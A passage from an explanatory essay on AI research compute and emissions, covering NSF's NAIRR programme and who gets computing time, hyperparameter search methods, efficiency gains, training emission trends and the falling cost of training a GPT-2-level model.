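That money may shrink. For the financial year that began in October 2026, the White House asked for $3.96 billion in ordinary annual funding for NSF, including $655 million for AI, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut from the $8.75 billion that Congress had approved for the year before, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science associations.

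### Who owns the machines

NAIRR differs most from the 2019 proposal in who owns the hardware.

| | 2019 proposal | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the machines | Shared academic centres | Federally funded centres and private companies |
| Who pays | Government, through research funders | Federal agencies, plus companies and nonprofits that donate resources |
| Who qualifies | All academic researchers | US researchers and educators |
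| How users get time | Not specified | They apply, and the programme reviews their requests |

The Senate bill would open NAIRR to some people outside universities, including staff at nonprofits, federal agencies and small businesses that have received federal funding. It would let NSF charge fees, but would also require a free tier. The size of that tier would depend on "available funds and anticipated costs and demand", so a small budget could leave very little free computing.

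Part of the system resembles what McCallum and his co-authors wanted. The Texas centre leads NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a separate project that its director expects to supply much of the computing NAIRR users need. But NAIRR also depends on gifts from more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The 2019 paper objected to poorer groups' reliance on commercial clouds, and donated cloud credits leave that reliance in place. Students learn the donor's tools and write code for its platform, and the company can stop giving at any time. Donors also keep some influence over who gets what, since the call for proposals describes their technical representatives as "directly involved in the allocation" of their resources. A researcher who wants to publish something critical of a donor's products might hesitate to ask it for help.

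The main reply is that there isn't enough public money. According to the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, the number of researchers who need shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. The resulting 2026 study urges NSF to form partnerships with other agencies and with vendors. With so many partners, no single company controls the programme, and a researcher with donated GPUs can at least run the experiment. These are good reasons to accept the gifts, but dependence on donors will ease only if researchers have enough public hardware to turn a donor down. NSF suggests that the operations centre track activity by resource provider, and publishing those numbers would show how close NAIRR is to that point.

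Switzerland has gone further towards a single large pool of GPUs. A survey respondent reported that the country's universities would soon share H100s, the generation of GPU after the A100. Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed this and found that 10,000 were planned.

In August 2026, NSF also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which universities will work with state and local governments, companies and philanthropists to expand access to computing. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that the program will start with 10 hubs, which would receive about $10 million each if NSF splits the money evenly.

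### Who gets the time

McCallum and his co-authors assumed that a publicly funded cloud would be open to everybody on equal terms. NSF's existing systems suggest that making computing widely available is not enough to achieve this. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions in all 50 states. Yet Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, those with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

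Some of that concentration is expected because R1 universities employ many researchers, and Allen and Taufer don't say what share of potential users work there. The figures also cover all kinds of scientific computing and mostly predate NAIRR. But the explanation Allen and Taufer suggest would apply to NAIRR too. Applying for resources takes time, and large universities have staff who help with proposals and budgets, while a lecturer with a heavy teaching load at a small college has to do this work alone. Some researchers may also not know how to use the shared systems.

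The operations centre's training and user support could therefore improve equity more than one might expect from a centre with no hardware budget. NAIRR reaches all 50 states, but that is weak evidence that this is working, since a programme could do the same by serving one big university in each. A breakdown by institution would be more useful, and the new portal may provide one, since NSF says in its call that the portal should let people see which institutions use the resource.

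## Efficient algorithms and hardware

The third recommendation is to prioritize efficient hardware and algorithms. Researchers who can't get more computing can still try to reduce how much they need. Few people would disagree with this recommendation, but it gives an individual researcher little to act on.

Strubell and colleagues recommended that the developers of popular machine-learning packages make random and Bayesian search easy to use, so that researchers have an alternative to grid search, the method used in LISA's 123 rounds of tuning.

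### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Much of the computation in a grid search is repetition. Suppose a team can run nine trials to set the learning rate, which affects the score a lot, and a second hyperparameter that barely matters. With a grid of three values for each, the team trains nine models but tests only three learning rates, three times each. In a random search, the team draws both values afresh for every trial, so nine trials test nine learning rates.

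If only a tenth of the range of learning rates works well, and nobody knows which tenth, at least one of three evenly spaced values will fall in it about one time in three. At least one of nine random values will fall in it 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹).

Random search loses this advantage if both settings matter equally. Suppose the good values of each setting cover a third of its range. An evenly spaced three-by-three grid will always include a good combination, while nine random trials will miss about 35% of the time. But in practice some settings usually matter much more than others, according to research cited in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022). Grids also grow quickly as settings are added. Trying three values for each of five settings takes 243 trials, whereas a team using random search can stop whenever its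 money runs out.

Random search would also help with the first recommendation. Dodge's team proposed a formula for reporting how much tuning a model needs. The formula assumes random trials, so researchers who switch from grid search can use it without extra work.

A Bayesian search uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, which predicts the score of every untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks a setting whose predicted score is good or very uncertain. This usually takes fewer trials than grid or random search, but it works best when the trials run one after another. That makes it less suited to a team like LISA's, which had about 58 GPUs running at once.

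### What researchers use

Packages for random and Bayesian hyperparameter search, such as Hyperopt, already existed in 2019. Strubell and colleagues wrote that NLP researchers rarely used them, probably because they did not work well with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main frameworks for building neural networks, and came with no simple examples. That obstacle has mostly gone. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many NLP researchers use to train models, has supported hyperparameter search since 2020 through packages such as Optuna, which offer both methods.

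It is less clear that tuning habits have changed. Varoquaux, in *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, found that authors at two leading machine-learning conferences mostly tuned by hand or by grid search, often with 50 or fewer training runs. When Hasebrook and colleagues surveyed 71 practitioners, manual tuning was still the most common method, but Bayesian search came second, ahead of grid and random search. However, they asked which methods people had ever used, not how often. People who answer a questionnaire about tuning probably care about it more than most.

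In the neighbouring field of using neural networks to predict how fast software will run, *Deep Configuration Performance Learning* (2024) found that 63 of 99 studies tuned hyperparameters by hand and 25 used grid search.

Hasebrook and colleagues also interviewed 20 practitioners, and their answers suggest that better software solves only part of the problem. One complained about the extra code needed to run a search on a cluster. But two academics chose grid search because Bayesian search was uncommon in their fields and they would have had to explain it in their papers. Others tuned by hand because seeing the effect of each change taught them about the model. Another said that people in their field preferred to adjust a pretrained model by hand, which avoids a large search.

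### Accuracy and efficiency in published research

In their 2020 restatement, Strubell and colleagues offered some evidence that the field cared more about accuracy than efficiency. They used a random sample of 20 papers from each of ACL 2018, NeurIPS 2018, AAAI 2019 and the computer-vision conference CVPR 2019, labeled as aiming at accuracy, efficiency, both or neither. Accuracy was clearly the more common aim. They also searched the titles of 1,149 AAAI 2019 papers for "efficien" and found it in 40, or about 3.5%.

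Twenty papers are too few to compare conferences. The title search also misses papers about "fast" or "compressed" models and includes papers on "sample-efficient" learning, which needs less data but not always less computing. Still, if the field gave the two aims equal weight, these errors would have to be very large to hide it.

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated that the architecture search that produced the Evolved Transformer cost about $150,000 or more in rented computing. The search improved the best score for English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard scale that runs to 100.

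The search's emissions alone give a slightly unfair picture, because the search also found a more efficient model. According to Patterson and colleagues, Google later used the design in a chatbot called Meena and avoided 48 tons of CO2e, 15 times what the search had emitted.

EMNLP hosted the first SustaiNLP, a workshop on simple and efficient language processing, in 2020, and the main NLP conferences now have a separate track for papers on efficient or "green" methods. The track gives reviewers a reason to accept a paper that matches the best accuracy with less computation, but its existence doesn't show how much of the field's effort has shifted toward efficiency. Repeating the 2020 labelling exercise with a larger sample of papers from a recent conference would be an easy way to measure that.

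### A 57-fold cut in emissions

Patterson and colleagues calculated how much efficiency could reduce the energy use and emissions of one translation model. The larger Transformer, running on eight P100 GPUs in an average US data centre, used 316 kWh and emitted 136 kg of CO2e. The Evolved Transformer, running on eight of Google's TPU v2 chips in Iowa, reached slightly higher accuracy while using 30 kWh and emitting 2.4 kg. The difference comes from four changes whose effects multiply.

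| Factor | Change | Reduction | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Transformer to Evolved Transformer | 1.2 times | Any researcher |
| Processor | P100 GPU to TPU v2 | 6.2 times | Whoever buys or rents the chips |
| Data centre | PUE of 1.59 to 1.11 | 1.4 times | The operator, or a customer who can choose between operators |
| Energy supply | US average to Google's supply in Iowa | 5.4 times | The operator, or a customer who can choose a location |

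The last factor depends on how emissions are counted. Iowa's grid was slightly more carbon-intensive than the US average, but Google's figure is low because it subtracts clean power that the company bought on the same grid for the same hour. Without that subtraction, emissions fall 9.5-fold, to 14 kg, instead of 57-fold. Luccioni and colleagues want companies to report emissions based on the local grid, because companies can under-report by buying renewable energy certificates. Google's hourly matching is stricter than that, but the 9.5-fold figure better reflects what the engineering achieved.

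A researcher with a cloud budget can influence all four factors by choosing a chip, a provider and a region as well as an algorithm. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey of university hardware had no cloud budget. Researchers who have to use their university's cluster control only the algorithm, which made the smallest difference of the four.

Algorithms have since improved by more than that. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe a newer design called Primer that matched the original Transformer's quality and trained 4.2 times as fast. They calculated that Primer, newer chips and a location with cleaner electricity together cut emissions 747-fold over four years.

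### Savings spent on larger models

The main objection to the recommendation is that developers use the savings to train larger models. If a new chip halves the energy for each calculation and the next model needs ten times as many calculations, training it takes five times the energy.

Patterson and colleagues, the Google-led team behind the 747-fold figure, predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade if everyone in machine learning adopted four practices: using efficient models, chips designed for machine learning, cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. As evidence, they reported that machine learning took between 10% and 15% of Google's energy in one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use was growing, so this steady share meant that machine learning's energy use was rising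 at about the same rate as the rest of the company's, not levelling off.

Later figures point firmly upwards. Meta's Llama 3 family had already passed the largest estimate in the 2019 paper about 40 times over, and some newer models have gone far beyond that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for single models:

| Model | Year | Training emissions (tons of CO2e) |
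|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 588 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5,184 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 2024 | 597 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 8,930 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 72,816 |

The Grok 4 figure is very uncertain. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI of about 154,000 tons, which may include more than the training run. Newer models don't always have higher figures, as the estimate for DeepSeek v3 is about the same as that for GPT-3 four years earlier.

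Total emissions could shrink even if a few models were enormous, so the forecast needs to be tested against totals. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated emissions for 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Annual emissions rose from about 450 tons in 2020–21 to more than 40,000 in 2024–25. Most developers had disclosed little, so Wang and colleagues filled many gaps with averages. They put the uncertainty in their overall total at 40%, which is far too little to explain a rise of almost 90 times. The study also left out closed models, which probably emit more than open ones.

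Some of the recommended practices did spread, which weakens the defense that the forecast's condition was never met. Wang and colleagues found that training models on Nvidia's H100 generation of chips emitted about 56% less than training on the previous generation, for the same computation and the same electricity, but total emissions still rose. The decade has four years left, but there is no sign in these figures that a peak is near.

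It is harder to show that efficiency caused the growth, since companies might have built larger models anyway, but the power figures suggest that it at least made the growth possible. According to Stanford HAI, training Grok 3 took more than 100 megawatts, and the best chips now do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago. On the older chips, the same run might have needed most of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Grok's developer, xAI, probably would not have gone ahead if training had needed that much power. The recommendation has therefore not reduced the field's total emissions so far, and efficiency alone probably can't do so while developers keep competing to build larger models.

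### The falling cost of a fixed task

McCallum and his co-authors wanted to cut total emissions, but they also worried about researchers who couldn't afford to take part. Efficiency helps those researchers whatever the largest companies do, because it lowers the cost of any given task.

The cost of training a model of GPT-2's standard fell roughly 600-fold in seven years. The 2019 paper put the cost of training GPT-2 at up to $43,008, for a week on 32 of Google's chips. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73. An average LISA training job also cost $73 at 2019's on-demand prices, so the budget that developed LISA would now pay for nearly 4,800 models of GPT-2's standard.

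Part of the fall comes from better chips. But Karpathy credited many of his latest improvements to the nanogpt speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants all use the same hardware, so only better methods can win. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, nearly all the speed-up between 2024 and 2026 came from needing fewer calculations, while making the software run faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The software was already highly optimized when the contest began. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that AI agents had earned credit for four recent contributions by April 2026.

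These savings come from the algorithm, the one factor that someone on an old university cluster controls. The contest's code is public, so a student can copy the winning method without paying for the experiments behind it. With four H100s instead of eight, Karpathy's run should take around six hours.

Cheaper training doesn't help academics catch up with industry, because companies get the same savings and have far more to spend. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025 and one from a university. How much a researcher gains depends on the research question. A researcher studying how a small model learns grammar can now train dozens of them for the price of a laptop, but studying abilities found only in the largest models still requires asking a company for access.
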